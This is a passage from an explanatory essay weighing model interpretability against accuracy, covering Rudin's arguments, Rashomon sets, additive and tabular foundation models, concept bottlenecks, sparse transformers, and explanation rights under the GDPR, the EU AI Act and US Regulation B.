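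√((ln N + ln(2/ε)) / (2n))

For 1,000 models, 1,000 cases and ε = 5%, the worst-case limit is 7.3 percentage points. For 10^30 models, it is 19.1 points. With 100,000 cases, these limits fall to 0.7 and 1.9 points, so the advantage of a small family nearly disappears. The real difference is usually much smaller than the limit.

Simulated data can show how close complex models come to a known formula. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) generated 50,000 cases from known formulas and measured the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. When the formula was linear, it scored 0.707, compared with 0.703 for a neural network, 0.698 for boosted trees and 0.693 for a random forest. Boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees,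 each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The complex models' extra flexibility slightly lowered their scores because there was no pattern beyond the linear formula to fit.

### Rudin's case against a necessary trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She says that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on properly prepared tables whose columns have a natural meaning. She allows that some important decision may need a black box, but says she had not come across such a case in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and credit.

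Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, whereas the three-rule list described earlier uses only age, sex and the number of prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of true and false positives.

A long questionnaire can also lose accuracy in use. If 1% of entries contain a typing error and errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries have at least one error, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

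The COMPAS comparison shows that a long secret formula doesn't always predict better than a short public one. It doesn't test readable models against the best complex ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner published it. For that test, she relies on other studies, in which standard machine-learning methods and readable ones predicted new arrests about equally well.

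Two of her other cases are closer to such a test. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models did as well as black boxes on this data, and her own team won a prize with an additive model. In a project on failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on the same data. Researchers found mistakes in the data and false assumptions about it by reading the results, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate final models were short and had meaningful inputs.

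The power-grid case is a good reason to distrust comparisons on a fixed dataset, because they leave out what people learn from a readable model and can use to improve the next one. But Rudin worked on these projects herself and also helped develop the three-rule list. These examples show that the trade-off can be absent, but they don't establish how often that happens.

She also explains why published differences may be too large. Journals and conferences often reject papers that report little or no gain, so researchers have a reason to leave out strong competing methods and data sets where their own method does badly. They may also spend more effort tuning their own method. She adds that tuning can change one algorithm's performance by more than the difference between two algorithms. The same pressures affect researchers who invent readable models.

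### Many models that are about equally good

Breiman also observed that many different models often describe the same data set about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. It later became the basis of the main theoretical argument against a necessary trade-off between explainability and accuracy.

Semenova and colleagues define the Rashomon set as all the models in a family whose training error is at most θ above the lowest possible. If the lowest error is 10% and θ is 5 percentage points, every model with an error of up to 15% belongs to the set. When the set is large, it probably contains a model that people can read.

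Suppose there are 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are good and 526 are simple. If the simple models are a random sample of all the models, the chance that at least one of them is good is about 99.5%. If only 0.1% of all models are good, the same chance requires 5,156 simple models.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random selection, and they prove a more realistic version of their result under two other conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must have only a small effect on its error. A large Rashomon set then contains many simple models. The first condition assumes much of what critics would dispute, namely that a readable model can closely imitate the best complex ones. That condition is also hard to check in advance for a given table.

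They also tested the idea on 38 public data sets with five methods: logistic regression, single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines (which can also draw complicated boundaries between "yes" and "no" cases). To estimate the size of the Rashomon set, they sampled 250,000 trees with up to seven levels for each split of the data into training and test cases. On every data set where the Rashomon set was large, the five methods' training results were within about 5 percentage points of one another, and the methods did nearly as well on new cases.

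"Large" here meant that roughly one tree in 10^39 was good enough. If simple models were scattered at random among the trees, it would take about 5 × 10^39 of them to be nearly certain that at least one was good enough. A table with 20 yes-or-no columns allows only about 3 × 10^11 trees with three questions on every path, so random scatter can't explain why simple models did well. They must be good far more often than random trees are. That is plausible, but it is a fact about these data sets and doesn't follow from the theorem.

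Five percentage points is also a generous margin. For a lender with 10,000 applicants, it could mean 500 more wrong decisions. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a simple model is often nearly as good.

Equal performance across methods is a less reliable sign that the set is large. In some data sets, all five methods did equally well although the measured set was small. Even so, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) draws on this work to recommend that developers first run several standard methods, which is easy. If the methods perform about equally well, a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. That search can take much more computing time and expert work.

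Equally accurate models can treat people differently. If two models are each right about 900 of 1,000 loan applicants, they may be wrong about different people, so up to 200 could get a different answer depending on which model the lender picked. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage because experts can choose the model they find most readable without losing accuracy. An applicant whom only one of the models rejects may disagree. A full explanation of that model would show why it rejected her, but not why the lender chose it over the other.

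### Engineered inputs

Accuracy scores don't show how much work went into a model's inputs. Deep networks tend to use raw or lightly processed data, while linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to perform as well. Lipton cites his own work with medical records, in which linear models came close to the performance of a network that reads measurements in sequence, but only by losing decomposability.

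Suppose a hospital measures a patient's heart rate every hour for two days. A network can take the 48 readings as they are. A linear model can give each hour a coefficient, but that won't capture how irregular the readings are. Someone might therefore add an input such as "standard deviation of the last six readings, divided by the average of the first day, or 0 if more than two readings are missing". The model still only multiplies this input by a coefficient, but a nurse who sees that the coefficient is −0.8 learns very little.

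A mechanistic explanation should start from the 48 readings, so it has to include the data preparation as well as the final sum. If the preparation takes 300 lines of code, a linear formula with ten terms is only the last step. Rudin's claim that simple models do as well "after preprocessing" is compatible with this, since some of the complexity may be in the preprocessing instead of the model.

This objection is strongest for measurements over time and other data where single columns mean little, and weak for tables whose columns are already things like age, income and number of late payments. A derived input can also be easier to interpret than the numbers it replaces, as with rent per square metre, which takes one division. Additive models need less engineering than linear ones because training finds the curve for each input.

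### Comparisons with additive models

Comparing a modern network with a plain linear regression understates how well readable models can predict, because additive models are more flexible and people can still read their curves. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets. They tried many settings for each model, 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data. There could still be a small average difference, or a large one on some data sets.

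*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviews 143 papers that applied both kinds of model to the same real data, covering 430 data sets. The papers reported that the network was better on 27% of the data sets, the additive model on 19% and neither on 9%. For the remaining 46% (the figures are rounded), they gave no clear verdict, often because they were about some other model. Doohan and colleagues also compared the reported scores directly and found that neither kind of model was consistently better.

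Networks tended to do relatively better on tables with more rows and columns, as expected from the overfitting example. This pattern was clear only in studies that measured AUC, and the advantage shrank over the years the review covers, 1998 to 2024.

The review is a weak test of what large networks can do. Half the data sets with a known size had no more than 1,400 rows, and half had no more than seven inputs. Most of the networks had one or two middle layers. Only about a third of the data sets came with enough detail to count the network's parameters. The median was 21, so many of these networks would fit on the worksheet that Slack and colleagues gave their participants.

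Differences between papers also accounted for 76% to 97% of the variation in results that the characteristics of the data didn't explain, depending on the measure. Part of the reason is that papers often use several similar data sets. Differences in tuning and data preparation, which most papers don't describe fully, may explain much of the rest.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 data sets. It did not include black boxes, so it doesn't measure whether readable models predict less well, but it shows that the choice among readable models matters. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a suitable formula, consistently ranked at the top. For yes-or-no questions, there was no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a data set didn't reliably indicate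 which method would do best on it.

A developer who tries only logistic regression may therefore blame interpretability for the weakness of one method. However, Billa and colleagues found that alternatives designed to produce especially short models took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax".

### Tabular foundation models

For years, boosted trees were the strongest models for tabular data. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) compared six families of model on 18 data sets. When all the training data were available, boosted trees did best on 50% of the data sets and random forests on 33%. The other four families, which include linear models, accounted for the remaining sixth.

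Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, now lead many rankings. They are transformers trained on a huge number of artificial tables. To make a prediction, such a model typically takes the whole training table and the new row as input, and its parameters stay fixed. According to Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, one of these models, TabPFN v2, was trained on about 100 million artificial data sets. Its developers reported in 2025 that, on tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, it outperformed in 2.8 seconds combinations of other models that had been tuned for four hours.

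AIMultiple, a firm of industry analysts, has compared the latest foundation models with boosted trees. "Mixed" tables contain both numbers and categories, such as a person's occupation:

| Tables | Leading foundation model, average AUC | Best boosted trees, average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 to 10,000 rows, mixed | 85.5% | 83.4% |
| Over 10,000 rows, mixed | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Over 10,000 rows, numbers only | 99.6% | 97.0% |

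Logistic regression did well on one group of purely numeric tables, averaging 91.2% against 93.7% for the leading foundation model. On the mixed tables it averaged only 77.5%. A linear model needs someone to turn categories into suitable numbers, so part of the low score may come from how this was done. An additive model might also have done better than logistic regression, so the figures don't show how much performance is lost by using the best readable model.

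The comparison by Kruschel and colleagues predates TabPFN v2, and the papers in Doohan and colleagues' review appeared no later than November 2024. Their finding that additive models predict about as well as black boxes therefore covers only older black boxes. If additive models perform about as well as boosted trees, the AIMultiple figures suggest that they now score about two points of AUC below the best models on mixed tables. This estimate is rough because it combines studies that used different data.

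Foundation models are also harder to explain in full than boosted trees. The trace of a boosted model for one loan applicant starts from her own data, while that of a typical tabular foundation model also includes the records of every customer in the training table, all of which affect her score through the transformer's layers. The lender couldn't give her the full input without revealing other people's finances.

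### Why average rankings can mislead

Benchmarks often summarise their results as a win rate or an average rank, and neither includes the size of the gap. Suppose a black box and an additive model have the following accuracies on four tables:

| Table | Black box | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| B | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| C | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| D | 70.0% | 80.0% |

The black box is more accurate by 0.2 points on each of three of the four tables, which gives it the better average rank, 1.25 against 1.75. But it is 10 points less accurate on the fourth, so its average accuracy is lower, at 80.9% against 83.25%. A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the benchmark. If ten versions of boosted trees all beat the additive model by 0.1 points, the additive model ranks eleventh although it is almost as accurate as the best model.

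*When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?* (2023) criticises earlier studies for comparing kinds of model only by average rank. It adds that nearly all of them used fewer than 50 data sets or did not tune the competing models properly.

Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports a win rate of about 83% for the newest foundation models on the TabBench V2 benchmark. The result varies with the type of data set. The benchmark also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data, which may not be true for a lender whose model dates from before a recession.

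The gap of 2.6 points in the last row of the AUC table comes from a single dataset, about electricity, which is the only one in AIMultiple's group of large numeric tables with a yes-or-no outcome. The gap may therefore not hold for other large tables. In an earlier edition of AIMultiple's benchmark, XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, narrowly came first on large numeric tables.

*TabArena* (2025) addresses some of these problems by updating its benchmark continuously. It began with 14 advanced models and two simple baselines, and the organisers worked with the developers of most of the less familiar models to set them up. They run each model only on tables within its limits, which for TabPFN v2 meant at most 10,000 training rows. This is fair to the models, but a plain average of scores would cover different tables for different models. According to Codesota, the organisers chose 51 data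 sets from a pool of 1,053, so the result also depends on which tables they considered suitable.

Results can also depend on how people prepare the data. For *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, 127 graduate students repeated the experiments with the same random seed, but their estimates of how quickly error falls with more data varied by about 14% because they handled categories, missing values and other details differently.

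### How much a gap matters to a decision

An AUC of 85.5% instead of 83.4% means that, out of 1,000 pairs of one customer who will default and one who won't, the model puts 21 more in the right order. The effect on lending decisions depends on the lender's risk cutoff. If the lender approves everyone whose predicted risk is below 10%, better ordering of people with risks of 1% and 2% changes no decisions, but better ordering near 10% could change many.

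A difference in accuracy is easier to translate into decisions and money. For 10,000 applicants, one percentage point is 100 decisions. If a wrong decision costs the lender 5,000 euros on average, the more accurate model saves 500,000 euros, which may well be worth more to the lender than a readable formula. With 200 applicants, it avoids two wrong decisions and saves 10,000 euros, and reading the model might uncover a mistake in the data that matters more.

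In medicine, choosing a transparent model that predicts less well can harm patients. Lipton warns that using transparent models to win doctors' trust might get in the way of better care in the long run. He advises checking that a demand for transparency is justified before giving up predictive power for it. The pneumonia project supports the case for transparency, because the networks' accuracy on past patients did not reveal what they had probably learned about asthma.

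The difference in accuracy has to be measured on each table of data, because neither consideration settles the question alone. Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing a black box for important decisions should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A hospital could then see whether a readable model would be less accurate by five points or by a tenth of a point, and the developer would have to try building one before claiming that none was good enough.

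## Can networks for images and language be built to be readable?

Readable models often do well on tables because each column already has a meaning, such as age or income. A single pixel or word means little without the ones around it, but a linear model gives it the same coefficient regardless of its surroundings.

Suppose a linear model has to recognise a 7 in images where each pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Some images show a white digit on black and others a black digit on white. An image and its negative add up to 1 at every pixel, so their two scores add up to the same total for every digit. If a score of at least zero means "7", no set of coefficients can accept both versions of a 7 and reject both versions of a 1, because the first requires that total to be at least zero and the second requires it to be below zero.

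Word counts have a similar problem. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, so any regression on word counts gives them the same output.

In 1998, LeCun and colleagues compared methods for recognising handwritten digits. A linear classifier on the pixels got 12% of the test images wrong, while LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, got about 1% wrong. Most photographs would be harder for the linear model, because these digits were centred and similar in size.

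Researchers have therefore tried to build networks in which at least part of the process is readable.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first turns the input into scores for a list of concepts that people have named, and the second calculates the output from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee x-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 species of bird using 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

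Suppose the bird model had only two attributes and gave a photograph a score of 3 for "black wings" and −2 for "hooked beak". If one species has coefficients of 1 and −0.5, its total is 3 + 1 = 4. If another has coefficients of 0.5 and 1, its total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the model picks the first species. This step from scores to species is as readable as the rent formula, but the scores themselves come from an ordinary deep network that remains opaque. In the x-ray model, the step from scores to prediction is also a network, though a small one, so only the ten scores are readable.

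People can also correct the scores. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score and recalculate the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that they substantially improved accuracy.

How much accuracy the bottleneck models lost depended on the task and the training method. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck model misidentified 19.9% when its two parts were trained together and 24.0% when they were trained separately. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models were no less accurate than the ordinary network.

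Someone also has to label the concepts in the training images. The attribute labels for the bird images were unreliable, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the attributes that most birds of that species had. A crow with its wings hidden was still labelled as having black wings. Training on these labels rewards the network for recognising the species first and working out the attributes from it, although the explanation implies that the network works out the species from the attributes.

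### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with a model that had to tell whether a digit was odd or even. Its only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the images contained no 4s or 5s. The true answer to both was always "no", so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

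Each score was a probability that depended on how closely the image resembled a 4 or a 5. For example, a 9 might get 0.10 for "is a 4" and a 0 might get 0.01. The second part of the model can learn that scores near 0.10 usually belong to odd digits. Training the concepts first, without the odd-or-even task, did not prevent this.

Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing from the list. In another of their experiments, the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the model had concepts for only two. A network given the true values of those two facts had an AUC of 0.875, while the bottleneck model reached 0.999. Its two concept scores must have carried information about the third fact, so an explanation that mentions only the two named concepts would be false.

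The arithmetic of a leaky model is still exact, but its intermediate values are mislabelled. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male". Leakage doesn't lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage into the task as

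I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, Ĉ is the concept's score, C its true value and Y the right answer. He argues that some leakage is necessary in practice, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model without the concept "scales", for instance, can't reliably recognise reptiles unless that information gets through some other way. He also shows that a leaky model can still respond correctly when people correct its concepts. That is a good defence of leaky models as tools, but a patient who reads "bone spur: 0.8" would still not know what else the 0.8 contains.

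Tests for leakage have improved. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so the labels can't help predict the right answer. A model that still predicts well must get its information some other way. The paper's design shows no sign of leakage, but another design, which needs no human concept labels, leaks strongly.

A low leakage figure can also be misleading. Among four designs in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the one with almost no leakage predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

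The gap in accuracy between readable and opaque networks may be closing. Espinosa Zarlenga wrote in June 2026 that readable models without human concept labels still tended to be less accurate than opaque networks. In October, *AnyBottle* (2026) reported that, on six image data sets, one such model was at least as accurate as the opaque network it learned from.

High accuracy alone is weak evidence that the concepts matter. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) cites findings that even random words, if there are enough of them, can serve as "concepts" without loss of accuracy, because the final layer can reconstruct the original network's internal values. This objection applies less to AnyBottle because it uses few concepts. On three of the data sets, it reaches 90% of its full accuracy with at most 27 concepts.

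### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of an image with examples from its training. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes three stages:

1. An ordinary network turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers.
2. The model compares these lists with those of its stored prototypes and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype.
3. A final layer multiplies the similarities by coefficients and adds up the results for each class.

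If a photograph has a similarity of 0.9 to a red head and 0.2 to a striped wing, and the coefficients for a species are 3 and 2, the total is 2.7 + 0.4 = 3.1. A reader can check this sum and look at the prototypes. But the first stage, which determines what counts as similar, is opaque. Two patches might match because both show a red head or because both are slightly blurred.

Chen and colleagues introduced the design in 2019 as ProtoPNet and reported a loss of at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy on bird photographs. Later studies found problems with its readability:

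- In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), ProtoPNet's prototypes mostly captured low-level image traits instead of parts of objects.
- *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows examples, using a vision transformer for the first stage, in which the matching areas lie mostly in the background.
- *Birds look like cars* (2025) built bird classifiers with pictures of cars as prototypes. It argues that accuracy can't establish whether a model is interpretable, and that the design only looks interpretable.

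Prototypes therefore give a true account of the final sum and a doubtful account of what the network recognised.

### A separate linear model for each image

*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) requires an explanation to construct the prediction. Its numbers must come from the model itself, the model must use them directly in a simple calculation, and they must apply to features with a clear meaning. LIME and SHAP fail this test because they estimate their numbers from outside the model. Lobet and Chiaromonte also consider concept bottlenecks unreliable because the meaning of a learned concept is open to dispute.

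Their own design, called PiNets, uses the formula

y = a + b² × Σ πᵢ(x) × zᵢ

A deep network takes the image x and produces a coefficient πᵢ for each pixel. The model multiplies each coefficient by that pixel's brightness zᵢ and adds up the results. It then multiplies this sum by b² and adds a to get a score, where a and b are the same for every image. Suppose an image has three pixels with brightnesses of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, and the network gives them coefficients of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The sum is 0.05 + 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.25. If b² is 2 and a is −2, the score is 2 × 1.25 − 2 = 0.5. A score above zero means that the image contains a triangle.

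The linear maps of language models described earlier are derived from ordinary networks after training, whereas a PiNet multiplies the inputs by their coefficients as its last step. As in those maps, the coefficients don't show how the output would change if an input changed. Lobet and Chiaromonte write that their design moves the black box from the features to the coefficients, so a reader can see that the second pixel contributed 0.72 to the sum, but not why its coefficient was 0.9.

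Their experiments also show that an explanation can meet the requirement of constructing the prediction and still be useless to a reader. They trained PiNets on artificial images of squares, circles and triangles. One version had a poorly suited network for producing coefficients. It classified the images accurately, but its coefficients picked out the triangles hardly better than chance. Versions whose networks preserved the layout of the image picked out the triangles much better.

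PiNets took about twice as long to train as ordinary networks. They lost no accuracy on the artificial shapes, but that task is so easy that it gives little evidence about whether they would lose accuracy on photographs.

A test on satellite images of floods was more realistic. One network learned from maps on which people had marked the flooded pixels, and a PiNet learned only from the number of flooded pixels in each image. The PiNet's maps were less accurate. Their overlap with the true flood was 25.6% of the combined area, compared with 33.2% for the other network. The PiNet estimated the total flooded area better, with an average error of 1,110 pixels instead of 2,582, but it had been trained directly to predict that total.

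### Transformers with most weights at zero

The designs so far make the last step of a network readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the inner steps readable too. They trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

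One task was to close a piece of text in the code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in three steps:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
3. A positive value makes the model write a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

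The researchers call such a mechanism a circuit. This one has 12 nodes (neurons or channels that carry values) and 9 edges (the nonzero weights between them).

To measure circuit size, the researchers made up 20 tasks, each with two possible answers. For each one, a program froze as many nodes as possible at their average values while keeping the model's error on the task below a fixed limit. Circuit size was the number of edges left, averaged over the tasks. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well.

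Understanding a circuit also helped the researchers predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether a list is nested inside another, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. They reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way.

In models of a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the models larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. However, the researchers could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

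Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. The researchers conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train new models is a downside he accepts for the sake of clean circuits.

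Gao and colleagues also tried the method on existing dense models. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal values of each into those of the other. When they changed the value in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used a dense model with only four layers, and they call the results preliminary.

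### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small circuit can do a task without being the mechanism that the full model uses. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the same program found a circuit of about 30 nodes for the nonsense task of writing "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The circuit for the real task of choosing "he" or "she" had about 10 nodes.

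In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The program searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by producing the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

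Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. These results are evidence against the method of finding circuits more than against sparse models. Gao and colleagues had checked that removing a circuit badly damages performance on its task, but they acknowledge that their circuits don't pass the strictest tests of faithfulness.

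In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule counted only if it also worked on new text. They found such rules for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Sparse training clearly helps, but the method found no short description for most nonzero weights. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

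The benefit of sparsity may not extend to images. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed weights from vision transformers and found that their circuits had fewer weights but just as many nodes. But these networks started out dense, so training an image network to be sparse from the beginning might still help.

### Language models with few active neurons

Another approach limits how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories. Each layer has 8,192 neurons, and for each token the model keeps the eight largest values and sets the rest to zero.

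The model assigns a probability of 98% to "eat" as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven neurons are enough to reproduce 95% of that probability when all the others are set to zero. Some respond to words in the prompt, one to a character's hunger, and others to verbs. Strongly reversing the hunger neuron made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough.

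The researchers tested whether the neurons are readable by having a language model describe 100 of them and then use each description to predict which texts would activate the neuron. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing. The readable model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one.

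Only these neurons are sparse, while the attention steps between them are ordinary. Finding the eight largest values also requires calculating all 8,192, which takes about 2.1 million multiplications per layer for each token. As with the local formulas of a ReLU network, the explanation is short only for a reader who accepts without checking which neurons were active.

### How much of the process becomes readable

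Every network already has a full trace, and these designs add a meaning for some of its intermediate values.

For images, the readable values appear only near the end of the network. The bird model's readable part takes 112 × 200 = 22,400 multiplications to score all the species, while the network before it takes about 5 billion. The readable part can show a birdwatcher which attributes decided between two species, provided the attribute scores don't leak other information, but it can't show why the model saw black wings.

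Sparse transformers come closer to the definition because a person can follow some of their circuits from the input to the output, weight by weight. So far, people have done this only for small models and simple tasks, and each circuit took about a day of a researcher's time. The whole model still performs far too many operations for a person to step through. With 10 million nonzero weights, processing one token takes about 20 million operations, or about 230 days at one operation per second.

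## What do laws require, and what is offered in place of the full process?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK in the court papers, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing too low. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision that seriously affects them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what this phrase requires.

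The firm had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal came to the opposite result. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued again, and the new court asked an expert what the firm had to disclose. The expert's list came close to a mechanistic explanation:

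- the personal data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, like the bins of a credit scorecard.

The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, because they can't contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, so a trace of a network's calculation doesn't either. The firm must still explain the calculation, however complex it is. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far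 different personal data would have changed the result.

A short trace might still be acceptable, because the Court objected to length and complexity. For example, a lender with a six-term formula could probably give the customer the whole calculation, with each term explained in plain words.

A simple explanation is also inadequate if it doesn't match the real calculation, because it must cover the procedure "actually applied". The firm therefore has to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the one that led to the refusal.

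CK can't recalculate her score from a concise explanation, so she can't check it directly. The Court partly addressed this problem by ruling that a firm that considers its formula a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the customer may see. It also held that an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR. The full process can therefore still matter as evidence for a judge, even though it is not the explanation the customer receives.

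### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The GDPR right applies to fully automated decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions that people make based on a high-risk system's output, in areas such as employment, education and essential services. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

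A trace would be both too long and too narrow for this purpose. If a loan officer refuses an application after seeing a model's score, the trace ends at the score and can't show how much she relied on it or what else she considered.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical reach is unclear. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change the article or its date, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the areas that Article 86 covers. Until then, a company could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk.

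The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exemption covers everything in the Act except its bans, so a lender that keeps an old model might not have to provide explanations under Article 86 for years. Public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

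American lenders must state their main reasons for refusing credit, and those reasons must be specific. This requirement comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (WBK, *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*).

In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify those reasons. In 2023, the CFPB added that lenders can't pick reasons from its sample form if those reasons are inaccurate. The agency withdrew the 2022 guidance, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), in May 2025. This removed an interpretation, but the requirement itself is still in the statute and the regulation.

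Regulation B changed in July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. The regulation no longer includes the "effects test", under which a practice could count as discrimination because of its results. It also has a narrower ban on discouraging applicants and new limits on special-purpose credit programmes. Two organisations are challenging the changes in court, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

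A trace would not satisfy Regulation B because it doesn't pick out the principal reasons. According to the regulation's official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. The commentary also allows a lender to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be a sufficient reason.

Even a simple scoring system doesn't determine which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary lets lenders choose the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below an average. The average can be that of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant has 10 points each for income and length of employment:

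| | Income | Length of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 10 | 10 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 20 | 15 |
| Average of all applicants | 13 | 18 |

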